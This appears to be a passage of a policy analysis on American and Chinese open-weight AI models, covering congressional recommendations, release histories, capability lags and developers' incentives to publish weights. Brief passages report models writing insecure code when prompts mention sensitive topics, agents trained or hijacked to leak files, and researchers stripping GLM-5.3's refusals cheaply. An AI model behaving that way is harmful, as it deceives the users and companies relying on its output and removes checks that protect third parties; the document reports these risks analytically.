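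The risks depend on what a company lets the model do. A model that only summarises support calls can get a summary wrong, but it cannot send the calls elsewhere. A coding agent that can run commands and use the internet could in principle leak a customer's files if someone had trained it to do so in certain situations or an attacker hijacked it. Some file formats for weights can also carry ordinary malicious code, which runs when a user opens the file.

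The committees' best evidence of a problem in the weights themselves came from independent researchers, who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Such a flaw can affect a company even if the model never connects to servers in China, because the company puts the insecure code into its own product. The finding doesn't show that anyone intended the flaw, but ordinary testing could easily miss it, since few testers would mention those topics when asking for code.

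Uren calls the committees' account of the risks "a bit handwavy". He argues that any AI system might have flaws that are hard to detect, and that companies should take precautions wherever a model comes from. DoorDash told the committees that it took precautions by treating all model inputs and outputs as untrusted, allowing only safe file formats, and using digital fingerprints to check that nobody had altered the files. The fingerprints can confirm that a file is the one DoorDash tested, but not that the developer trained the model honestly.

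The chairmen thought their comparison understated the difficulty of removal, because people can adapt and rename a model and put it into other products without saying where it came from. A derived model is indeed harder to find than a radio on a tower, but once a company has found it, it is usually much easier to remove. DoorDash's worst case was six months for one system, whereas the government's programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment cost billions.

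### Dependence on future models

A stronger version of the chairmen's warning concerns what happens once American companies rely on Chinese models. Some Chinese developers had already begun requiring large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing was also considering limits on which models could be released. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes reported meetings at which China's commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai discussed simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, conclude that China was moving towards releasing basic abilities freely, reviewing frontier models for security, and restricting the most sensitive ones to domestic use.

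Limits like these would not disable the copies that Americans already have. Airbnb could keep running its Qwen models indefinitely, but they would slowly fall behind newer ones. The company would then have to switch, which should be manageable if a good American open model exists. There might not be one if American developers had given up competing with free Chinese models. Mark Montgomery of FDD argued that China uses state policy and capital to eliminate competition (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). If he is right, the most important remedy is an American alternative. A ban on Chinese models would protect the market for one, but American developers would still have to build it.

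### Finding out which models companies use

Several of the chairmen's 12 recommendations were meant to make Chinese models easier to trace. They proposed a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components in a product. Composer 2 shows why buyers might want such a list. The public learned that it was built on Kimi only after an independent developer identified the base model. A defence contractor that bought Cursor before then could have unknowingly used a Chinese-derived model.

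Reuters reported in November that the administration was considering whether to require American companies to publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, including open ones, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models* describes the plan as a "name and shame" campaign, meant to discourage use of the models without restricting it outright.

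A hospital that receives a bill of materials, or list of components, can check whether the model in its scheduling software has a known weakness. Airbnb's guests would learn little about their safety from a public announcement that the company uses Qwen, since it runs the model in the United States, but the announcement might embarrass Airbnb. To be useful for security, a disclosure would also have to include the model's version, where it runs and what it can do.

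Both measures also need a definition of a Chinese model. Anysphere did a lot of training on top of Kimi K2.5, and another company might train an American model on Kimi's answers without using its weights. A broad definition could cover both cases, while a narrow one would let companies avoid the rules by renaming the model and training it a little further. Small companies that buy AI from others might not know enough to comply unless their suppliers had to tell them which models they were using.

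### Limits on where companies may use them

The chairmen wanted to bar Chinese-developed models from all federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process. They also wanted to stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on these models. This would extend Mullin's order on DeepSeek to other Chinese developers. Homeland Security could do part of this without Congress by issuing more orders under the 2018 act. It would have better grounds for some developers than for others, and Z.ai, for example, was already on the Entity List.

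The proposal for critical infrastructure went further. It would keep Chinese models out of high-risk functions at power companies, water systems and similar operators, many of which are private and do no work for the government. A hijacked AI agent that can open valves could do serious damage, and a power company has good reason to keep any model it can't trust away from the grid's controls. That argument is much weaker for a chatbot that explains bills. The chairmen limited the proposal to high-risk functions instead of whole companies, which avoided the worst overreach, but a regulator would still have to decide which functions qualify.

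None of these restrictions, including power companies' purchasing rules, would stop a hacker from downloading GLM-5.3. The committees reported that researchers had cut its refusals of harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, for an estimated $4,400. This is a good reason for power companies to strengthen their defences. Some of the other recommendations address this danger better, such as sharing information about AI-related threats, having the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency coordinate incident reports, and creating an independent board to investigate serious cases.

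### A national open-weight initiative

The chairmen's most ambitious proposal was a national programme for American open models. It would give developers public computing power and shared testing facilities, and the government would help create a market by buying what they build. Uren adds that the government could run a research competition like those of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Qualified developers would also get "lawful access to American frontier models for training".

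A lack of computing power had kept earlier federal programmes from producing frontier models. A programme to match the best Chinese open models would need far more money than the government had given Ai2 or the National AI Research Resource, and only Congress could provide it.

Anyone can download an open model for free, so federal agencies would have to pay for related services, such as hosting, support or versions trained for their own work. Companies that provide those services might have a reason to fund the next model. If the government also barred Chinese models from federal contracts, American developers would have a protected market, but they would still have to make models good enough for customers outside the government.

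The boldest part, the proposal for access to frontier models, would let developers of open models distil closed ones with permission. Anthropic forbids competitors to do this with Claude, so American open developers who follow the rules are at a disadvantage against any Chinese companies that ignore them. Uren approves of the idea but expects lobbyists for OpenAI and Anthropic to be outraged.

He says the government would still have to work out the legal route. It could pay closed developers for their models' answers, make access a condition of federal contracts, or ask Congress for a law. OpenAI and Anthropic have a reason to refuse a voluntary deal, since they would be helping to train a free competitor. Payment might persuade them if the government limited how many answers a developer could use, or if they could supply answers from older models.

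The chairmen's aims also conflict here. They wanted to penalise Chinese companies that extract abilities from American models, but a Chinese company could get some of the same abilities by downloading an open model trained on Claude's answers, without opening any fake accounts. The American programme would therefore speed up Chinese competitors as well as American developers. This drawback is easier to accept if Chinese companies can already get most of what they want by distillation, as the September advisory suggests, and harder to accept if controls on distillation start to work.

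Public support could also give the government some influence over safety. The White House had left open models out of voluntary testing in August. The government might require developers that wanted free computing power to accept tests before they published the weights, when testing is most useful. Developers that took no public support could still publish as before.

### The White House and Nvidia

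On November 24, a White House official told Reuters that the administration's "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support for" open-weight models. The quoted words don't distinguish American models from Chinese ones, although the administration was then considering the disclosure rule. Reuters listed only a few steps the administration had taken to support American open models, including public statements by OSTP director Michael Kratsios and the exemption from testing.

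The statement followed a crisis at Nvidia. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive over reports about his private life, and on November 23 the company's board said it would reinstate him. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Trump and Vice President J.D. Vance had personally intervened with the board, partly because they saw Huang as the protector of American open models. The White House did not comment on the connection.

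The reported intervention would be unusual for a president, but the reason given for it is hard to verify, and "in part" allows for other reasons. Nvidia is one of the world's most valuable companies and central to Trump's chip policy, so the White House might have wanted stable leadership there regardless of Huang's views on open weights. Luther Lowe, a representative of the startup investor Y Combinator, told Reuters that political trouble for Huang and Nvidia could be an early sign of a crackdown on open weights, which would hurt small companies.

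### The software industry's appeal and the next Congress

On December 2 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, saying that companies across many industries benefited from them, including through lower AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The chairmen had found similar benefits at Airbnb and DoorDash. The disagreement is about whether American companies should give up some of those savings before American open models catch up, and the answer depends partly on how sensitive the work is.

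Garbarino and Moolenaar published their recommendations 17 days after the November 3 midterm elections, in the last weeks of the outgoing Congress. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act and the China FIREWALL Act will lapse if they have not become law when that Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their supporters would then have to introduce them again. The new House will also have to decide whether to renew the Select Committee on China, which, unlike the Homeland Security Committee, is not permanent.

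## What American developers released and withheld, 2024 to 2026

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked for leading American open models and left it to developers to publish them. American developers have published many since. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which lead the market for closed models, have not published the weights of their best models. Meta came closest to doing so in October 2026, when it published a version of a model that had been its best in August.

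The table compares the main open releases with the best closed model that the same developer had on the market at the time.

| Date | Open release | Developer's best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | None |
| April 2025 | Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | None |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | o3, then GPT-5 two days later |
| November 2025 | Ai2's OLMo 3 32B | None |
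| December 2025 | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | None |
| April 2026 | Google's Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| July 2026 | Thinking Machines' Inkling | None |
| August 2026 | Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B | Muse Spark 1.2 |
| October 15, 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark Open 816B | Muse Wonder Full, released the same month |
| October 16, 2026 | Reflection AI's Beam 1.0 | None, though a larger model is planned |

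Since the Action Plan, an American non-profit, a chip company and two start-ups have each published their most capable model. None of them had a better closed model to sell. Their models don't seem to have been close to the frontier. The best American model came tenth in the ranking of open models that two House chairmen cited in November 2026.

### Meta's change of course

Meta began publishing its Llama models in February 2023. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. In a letter quoted in AI for Less Suffering, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "the first frontier-level open source AI model". Meta's licence let most people use and alter the model for free, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission.

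Zuckerberg's reasons for releasing Llama openly in 2024 were mostly commercial. He didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed model, and he hoped outside developers would make Llama cheaper and better. He also said that publishing the models cost Meta little because the company did not sell access to them. He discussed China mainly to answer an objection, arguing that closing American models would not keep them from the Chinese government because it was good at stealing them.

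Calling Llama 3.1 405B "frontier-level" was generous by at least one measure. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, with Llama 3.1 405B the first to do so. By then, Anthropic's closed models Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were well ahead of GPT-4.

Meta released the disappointing Llama 4 in April 2025 and later admitted that it had raised some published benchmark scores by using specially tuned versions it had not released, according to Fortune (2026). Llama models were still popular, and IBM's *LlamaCon* reports 1.2 billion downloads by that spring. Meta also previewed a much larger Llama 4 model, Behemoth, which it apparently never released.

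On July 30, 2025, a week after the White House released the Action Plan, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, although he still wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, as broadly as possible (Bellan, 2025, *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*). TechYes connects this warning to safety, since people can get around an open model's safeguards more easily.

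Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, on April 8, 2026. It was Meta's first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. At first, few people could use it outside Meta's own products. Quartz (2026) reports that Meta hoped to open later versions.

If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights the day the model came out, the United States would probably have had the world's best open model by about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into a single score. Muse Spark scored 155.1, while the best Chinese open models of early April scored no more than 150. GPT-5.4 Pro, the best closed model in Epoch AI's table at the time, scored about three points higher than Muse Spark.

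Meta soon started selling access to its models instead. It opened its first paid service for this, the Meta Model API, with Muse Spark 1.1, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. After that, Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that publishing models cost Meta little revenue fitted the company's business less well.

Meta returned to open releases on August 10 with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its size as 30 billion parameters and its licence as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. Meta distilled it from the larger, closed Muse Spark and promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the following weeks. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Zuckerberg said Meta could resume open releases because its new lab was now operating, which suggests that the closed period was partly a matter of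 timing.

The same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay that emphasized competition with foreign developers much more than his 2024 letter did. "Our goal should be for American open source models to be the best globally," he wrote (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). He opposed restrictions on foreign open models and wanted the government to remove obstacles for American ones, including disadvantages in access to training data. He also argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI.

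That argument suits Meta, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* points out that flexible rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over both companies and help it compete with Chinese developers. Zuckerberg preferred "close proactive collaboration" with the government to applying a fixed review process and timeline in every case.

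Meta kept its promise on October 15, a little over nine weeks later. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which the model uses 42 billion per token. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, so the new model needs about a tenth as much computation per token despite being twice as large.

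Muse Spark Open takes up 816 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that it runs on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, with a terabyte of memory between them. That is expensive for a hobbyist, but a small company could afford it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, by comparison, needs 2.8 terabytes. Businesses can also rent access to Muse Spark Open from several hosting companies (CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*).

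Meta said it gave the model extra safety training because other people could alter it and run it themselves. It also said the model had met the release criteria in Meta's own safety framework. Both steps are sensible, but neither lets outsiders check the result before release, and further training can remove the safeguards.

Meta claimed to have the most capable American open model. It did not claim to have passed the Chinese developers, the goal Zuckerberg had set in August.

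Meta also introduced two stronger models in October but kept them closed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) calls them "our most capable models to date". The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* reports that, on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Muse Wonder scored 52 and Muse Wonder Full scored 56, two points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Customers can pay for Muse Wonder through Meta's programming interface, but Muse Wonder Full is available only to subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's coding product.

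Meta released the weights of its previous generation of models at about the time it began selling the next one. If Muse Spark Open came out before Muse Wonder, it may have been Meta's best model on the market for a few days or, at most, about two weeks. Meta must have had Muse Wonder nearly ready by then.

### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence on August 5, 2025, thirteen days after the Action Plan. The model comes in two sizes, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. It was OpenAI's first open language model since GPT-2. The company at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had postponed gpt-oss in July for further safety tests, noting that the company could not take the weights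 back once they were out.

Altman wanted the release to "get AI into the hands of the most people possible" and hoped the model would lead to new kinds of research, according to Fortune (2025). He also said he was glad that people around the world would build on an open AI system created in the United States and based on democratic values. This last reason is very close to the Action Plan's argument about American values, though he didn't name China.

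OpenAI said that gpt-oss advanced the frontier of reasoning in open models. On Epoch AI's index, the larger version scored 140.8, while Alibaba's open Qwen3-235B, released 11 days earlier, scored 145.8. The estimate for gpt-oss ranges from 135 to 148, so the gap could be smaller. The larger gpt-oss model was about level with o3-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had released six months before.

Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.0, and kept it closed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 13 times as much computing as gpt-oss-120b, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. OpenAI has also kept its later flagships closed, including GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

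Google's open Gemma models are much smaller than its flagships. Google presents them as lightweight models for developers and researchers, built with the technology behind its closed Gemini models, and its main argument for them has not been about China. In June 2024 it released Gemma 2. The 9-billion-parameter version scored 119.5 on Epoch AI's index, below the 126.0 scored by the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 15 months earlier.

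Gemma 4 followed on April 2, 2026, with a 31-billion-parameter version. Epoch AI classes the model's terms as restricted and lists no overall score for it. Six weeks earlier Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 156.6 and is available only through Google's services. A company can use a 31-billion-parameter model to sort documents on its own computer, but the model can't replace Gemini on harder work, so Google risks few sales by publishing it.

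xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published older flagships instead of small models. It released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025. By the second release it was already selling Grok 4.

### Developers that publish their best models

Nvidia began publishing its Nemotron models before the Action Plan. In June 2024 it released a version with 340 billion parameters, mainly so that other companies could use the model's answers to train their own models. The most recent generation began in December 2025 with Nemotron 3 Nano, which has about 30 billion parameters. Nvidia releases the models under its own licence, which allows commercial use.

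Nvidia has often argued publicly for open models on the grounds of American leadership, as in the July 2026 letter it signed with Microsoft and others. The signatories compared open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. But Nvidia also profits from selling chips, whether its customers run Nemotron, Llama or Qwen.

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep the site open, The Next Web reported. Many people get open models, including Chinese ones, from Hugging Face. The US government might one day ask the site's new owner, an American chip company, to remove a Chinese model, which would make new copies of that model harder to find.

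The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) goes further than any of these companies by publishing its training data and code along with the weights. In November 2025 it released OLMo 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, including a version with 32 billion parameters, about 1/25 the size of Muse Spark Open. Ai2 gives scientific reasons for its openness, chiefly that researchers can't study how a model learned without seeing its training data. The language about national dominance came from the National Science Foundation when it announced its grant to Ai2.

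Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, with open weights in July 2026. Axios warns that the company may not release the weights of every later model. Thinking Machines has since released a second open model, Inkling 2 Small, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

Reflection AI, which promised the most, announced in *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* (October 2025) that it had raised $2 billion to build frontier models "accessible to all". Its chief executive, Misha Laskin, also named China. He called DeepSeek and Qwen a wake-up call and warned that if America did not respond, someone else would set the global standard.

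Reflection needed far more computing power than it had. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that the company agreed to pay $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029 for advanced Nvidia chips in a SpaceX data centre. The total at the full rate is $6.3 billion, about three times what Reflection raised in 2025. The National Science Foundation's entire five-year contribution to Ai2's project would cover about two weeks of these payments.

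Reflection released Beam 1.0 on October 16, 2026, a day after Muse Spark Open. Beam 1.0 was the smaller model in a staggered launch, and a larger one will reportedly follow in early 2027. FutureSearch, a forecaster, argues that Reflection got its chips too late to train a frontier model by the autumn. It also thinks the White House's decision to exempt open models from testing was one reason an early release became more likely, though Reflection may not have waited for a policy at all.

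FutureSearch calculates that Reflection's score would have to rise about 2.6-fold to match the leading open model, and gives Reflection an 8% chance of reaching first place before 2028.

### Anthropic

Anthropic appears never to have published the weights of a Claude model. None of the Claude models that Epoch AI lists from October 2024 to April 2026 are open.

Anthropic says its concern is safety, including the risk of biological weapons that Amodei described in July 2026. In response to China, he proposed controlling chips and distillation rather than keeping American weights secret.

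The safety argument for withholding weights is strong for a model such as Mythos but much weaker for Anthropic's old models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, from October 2024, scored 127.6 on Epoch AI's index. By April 2026 anyone could download Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, so publishing Haiku would have added almost nothing to what criminals could already do. NTIA's test of marginal risk would give little reason to withhold it. The same is true of OpenAI's original GPT-4.

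Companies can have other reasons for withholding the weights of old models. Competitors could study how they built a model, and a good free model might take customers from a cheap paid one. Amodei praised harmless open models in July, but Anthropic has not released any.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists two recent estimates of how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the delay had averaged three months since January 2023, equivalent to about seven points on its index. In May 2026, it found that the delay had averaged four months since January, or eight points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

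For the May estimate, Epoch AI calculated the delay for each day from January 1 to May 28 and averaged the results. To find each day's delay, it took the best open model available that day and counted the time since the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, on April 20, 2026. The first closed model to exceed that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and was released on November 18, 2025. The best closed model before it had scored 150.0. By a strict comparison, Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind closed models at release.

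Epoch AI uses a more lenient comparison for its main estimate. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. With the strict comparison, the average delay for the whole period rises from four months to six.

The lag may be longer than even six months. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train more aggressively for public benchmarks. Closed developers also withhold some of their best models, so the comparison omits them. The lag also varies by ability. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking.

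Chinese developers did most of this catching up. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the leading open model in early January 2026, and Kimi K2.6 led by the end of April. The best American open model with a score in Epoch AI's table appears to be gpt-oss-120b, released the previous summer. When GPT-5.5 Pro set a record of 159.4 in late April, Kimi K2.6 was about eight points behind it and gpt-oss-120b was almost 19 behind.

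An American business that refused to use Chinese models clearly faced a much larger gap than four months. If gpt-oss-120b was about as good as o3-mini, American open models were about 16 months behind by the end of May. That figure is rough, because the score for gpt-oss is uncertain and newer American models such as Gemma 4 had no score.

Muse Spark Open probably narrowed that gap. The best closed models passed the level of April's closed Muse Spark in February 2026, so if Muse Spark Open is at least as good as that model, it would be at most about eight months behind.

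## How competition with China changes the incentive to release weights

When a strong Chinese model is free, American developers cannot charge much for a model that is no better, so they have a reason to release its weights. They have far less reason to release a model that is well ahead. The US government presents open releases mainly as a way to win a contest with China, which adds a political reward for publishing. That reward probably changes the decision only in close cases, and the goal of beating China can also justify keeping the best American weights secret.

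### The developer's calculation

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and must choose between publishing the weights and keeping them to sell access. Its net gain from publishing, *G*, is:

*G* = *A* + *C* + *P* − *R* − *L* − *B*

- *A* is adoption value, which the developer gets when other people use and improve its model. It includes bug fixes, new recruits and influence over technical standards.
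- *C* is extra sales of complements, the things people buy to go with a model, such as chips, cloud computing and support.
- *P* is political benefit, such as goodwill, lighter rules or public money.
- *R* is the access revenue the developer gives up.
- *L* is the business it loses because rivals learn from the weights.
- *B* is the liability and blame it expects if people misuse the model.

The cost of training does not appear because the developer has already paid it.

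Adoption value is hard to measure. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated from Hugging Face data that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They concluded that developers publish mainly for the long run: outsiders adapt the model, the developer learns from their work, and its next model is better and attracts more users. But Jamison and Yu inferred this long-run value by choosing cost figures that fitted developers' actual decisions and then working out how much the future had to be worth, so their figure could include the value of political goodwill.

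The blame term, *B*, covers only the share of a release's expected harm that the developer bears itself. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) writes a laboratory's objective as its profit minus this share. If a release is likely to cause $150 million of harm and the developer expects to bear a tenth of it, through lawsuits or a damaged reputation, *B* is $15 million. The other $135 million falls on people who had no say in the decision. The paper also describes the opposite mistake, in which a company keeps a model closed because access is profitable and ignores what security teams lose.

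### What free rivals change and what Washington changes

| Term | Effect of strong free Chinese models | Effect of the competition framing |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption value | Lower, unless the American model is better | Higher if customers prefer or must use American models |
| Complement sales | Lower, since people already buy complements to run Chinese models | Higher if agencies pay for hosting and support |
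| Political benefit | Little direct effect | Higher |
| Lost access revenue | Much lower for models they match | Higher if the government keeps customers from using Chinese models |
| What rivals learn | Lower for models they match | Little direct effect, though officials may see Chinese gains as a national loss |
| Liability and blame | Lower for models they match | Lower if officials encourage release, higher if the Chinese army uses the weights |

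A developer that releases a model's weights gives up revenue from selling access to it, but it gives up less when customers can use a free Chinese model instead. Suppose a closed model would save a company $100,000 a year before the access fee, and a free Chinese model would save it $90,000 after the cost of running it. The company would pay at most $10,000 for the closed model, compared with up to $100,000 if the free model didn't exist. This effect doesn't depend on what US officials say about China.

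In practice, free models do not push the price of closed ones down that far. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, argues that customers buy a service, which includes software tools, reliable computing and a company to hold responsible when something fails. Publishing the weights gives away none of these. He estimates that the amount of text handled by the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on OpenRouter grew almost fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026. Their share of all text passing through the service fell from 64% to 23% over the same period because free models took most of the growth.

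Free rivals also reduce the incentive to train a better model. The forum post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* considers a closed company deciding whether to upgrade its model. If the company expects a better free model soon, it can expect to earn less from the upgrade, so it has less reason to race. That might reassure people who worry about racing, but it conflicts with the government's goal of having American companies build the best models.

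The competition framing supports restricting Chinese models as well as promoting American ones, and the restrictions encourage some American developers to release weights while discouraging others. Suppose the government bars its contractors from using Qwen. A contractor that wanted a free model would then have to pay for a closed American one, unless a good American open model exists. A company that sells access to its models would lose more revenue by publishing such a model than it would have before the restriction, while a company that sells support for open models would gain a protected market.

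The political benefit of releasing weights is also uncertain. By early December 2026, the administration had praised open models and exempted them from voluntary testing, but had offered commercial developers little money. Companies and their leaders can seek influence without releasing weights. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman became a top Trump donor in January 2026 with a $26 million gift to a political committee, MAGA Inc.

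Public money for AI could make developers less open. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a developer sets a fee and decides how much to disclose, while a customer builds a product on the developer's AI and may later switch to a rival. Disclosure helps the customer but also makes switching easier. A small government subsidy for the customer's use sometimes benefits everyone, but in other cases the developer raises its fee by more than the subsidy and discloses less. This result does not apply directly to weights that anyone can download for free, but it suggests a similar risk in the House chairmen's plan to support American open models through federal purchases. The government could reduce that risk by requiring developers to publish their weights to receive the money.

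### Two models, one developer

Suppose the same developer has two finished models. Model X is no better than the best free Chinese model, while model Y is well ahead of it. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Term | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption value | +60 | +200 |
| Complement sales | +30 | +100 |
| Political benefit | +10 | +40 |
| Lost access revenue | −40 | −600 |
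| What rivals learn | −5 | −150 |
| Liability and blame | −15 | −60 |
| **Net gain from publishing** | **+40** | **−470** |

Releasing the weights of a model better than any free alternative brings larger benefits than releasing one that free models already match. But the developer gives up far more revenue from selling access, because customers could not otherwise get anything as good for free. Rivals also learn more from it.

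The two causes can be separated by removing one at a time. Without the free Chinese model, the developer could charge much more for X, so suppose that publishing it would cost $250 million in access revenue instead of $40 million. If the other figures stay the same, including the political benefit, publishing X loses $170 million. With the Chinese model but without the political benefit, publishing X still gains $30 million. In this example, only the free Chinese model changes the decision.

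The framing matters when the decision is close. If the adoption value of X were $35 million lower, the developer would gain $5 million from publishing if it received the political benefit and lose $5 million if it didn't. For Y, the political benefit would have to exceed $510 million to change the decision. A government contract could be that large, but praise and an exemption from voluntary tests are unlikely to be enough.

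### Leaders and laggards

Developers behaved roughly this way before the Action Plan. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) compared the scores of 86 language models on MMLU, a broad exam scored out of 100, with that of the best open model available when each came out. For every ten points by which a model led the best open one, its developer was about ten percentage points less likely to publish it. Companies were less likely to publish than non-profits and universities, but Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to publish than other companies.

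Habibi's paper is dated two days after DeepSeek published R1, so neither R1 nor the Action Plan can explain the pattern. The pattern is a correlation, and safety concerns could explain it as well as commercial motives. After Habibi accounted for a model's lead over open models, its absolute score made almost no difference. This is evidence against the idea that developers simply become more careful as models improve. It doesn't rule out concern about marginal risk, which also depends on how far a model is ahead of what people can already download.

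*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without considering revenue. It models a winner-takes-all race in which each developer cares about its distance from its strongest rival. In this model, a developer publishes if outsiders' contributions help it more than the release helps that rival.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer has 60 points and the leader has 100. If the developer publishes, it gains five points and the leader gains two. The gap narrows from 40 points to 37, so the developer should publish. If the leader publishes, it also gains five points, but a runner-up with 95 gains eight. The lead shrinks from five points to two, so the leader should not publish.

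### Four kinds of developer

A chip seller has an incentive to publish its best models, because it gives up little revenue by not selling access to them and sells more chips when more people run AI. Nvidia does this, and did so before the Action Plan. The Straits Times notes that open models also give Nvidia customers beyond the handful of leading AI developers.

Nvidia's shares fell 17% in reaction to R1, a cheap open model that seemed to show that developers needed fewer chips. But according to Taboga, Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Open models help a chip seller only if lower prices increase the use of AI by more than efficiency reduces the computing needed for each task. So far that seems to have happened.

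A company that depends on access fees can be expected to keep its best model closed and publish only models that would earn it little. OpenAI fits this prediction, since gpt-oss was weaker than the closed models it was selling. Google's small Gemma models fit too, although Google has many other businesses. Anthropic fits only in part, because it has kept its best models closed but has never published an old one such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, which free models have long surpassed. Anthropic may expect more blame than OpenAI does, see less value in adoption, or worry more about what competitors would learn. All of these explanations are consistent with the equation.

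Google and OpenAI also signed the July letter in defence of open weights, although both sell closed models. Signing commits them to very little, and neither company has released the weights of its best model.

An advertising company has an incentive to publish its best models as long as it does not sell access to them. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) contrasts OpenAI, whose business goal is to have the leading model, with Meta, which can treat advanced AI as a tool for its other businesses. Meta published its Llama models when it earned no revenue from selling access, but kept Muse Spark closed until about the time it had a better model to sell.

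Meta's record therefore fits the calculation well, but it's poor evidence that the framing had much effect. In 2026 Mark Zuckerberg talked far more about foreign competition than he had in 2024, yet by then Meta was keeping its best models closed.

Startups have reasons both to release their weights and to withhold them. An interviewee in *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) said that startups were unlikely to publish their models because, unlike big companies, they have nothing else to sell. But a startup with no customers has no revenue from selling access to lose, and a free model can attract attention, staff and investors, so it may release the weights of its first model and keep later ones closed. Thinking Machines and Reflection AI both began with open models, which fits the argument for early release better, but whether they will keep releasing weights won't be clear until they have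 paying customers.

Reflection's argument about competition with China may also have persuaded private investors to fund it, or they may have invested only because they expected a good return.

The stock market's reaction to Kimi K3 gives some support to the idea that complements matter. Shares in Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and MiniMax, which both depend heavily on selling AI models, fell 35% and 17% respectively. Alibaba and Tencent, which have large cloud and consumer businesses, fell by about 1%, and the electronics company Xiaomi rose. Taboga warns that other news affected prices over the same days, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so these figures do not measure the effect of K3 alone.

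### How each release makes the next look safer

Judging releases by marginal risk makes each open release part of the baseline for the next. As the example of the amateur hacker showed, the risk added by each release may then look small even if the total increase is large.

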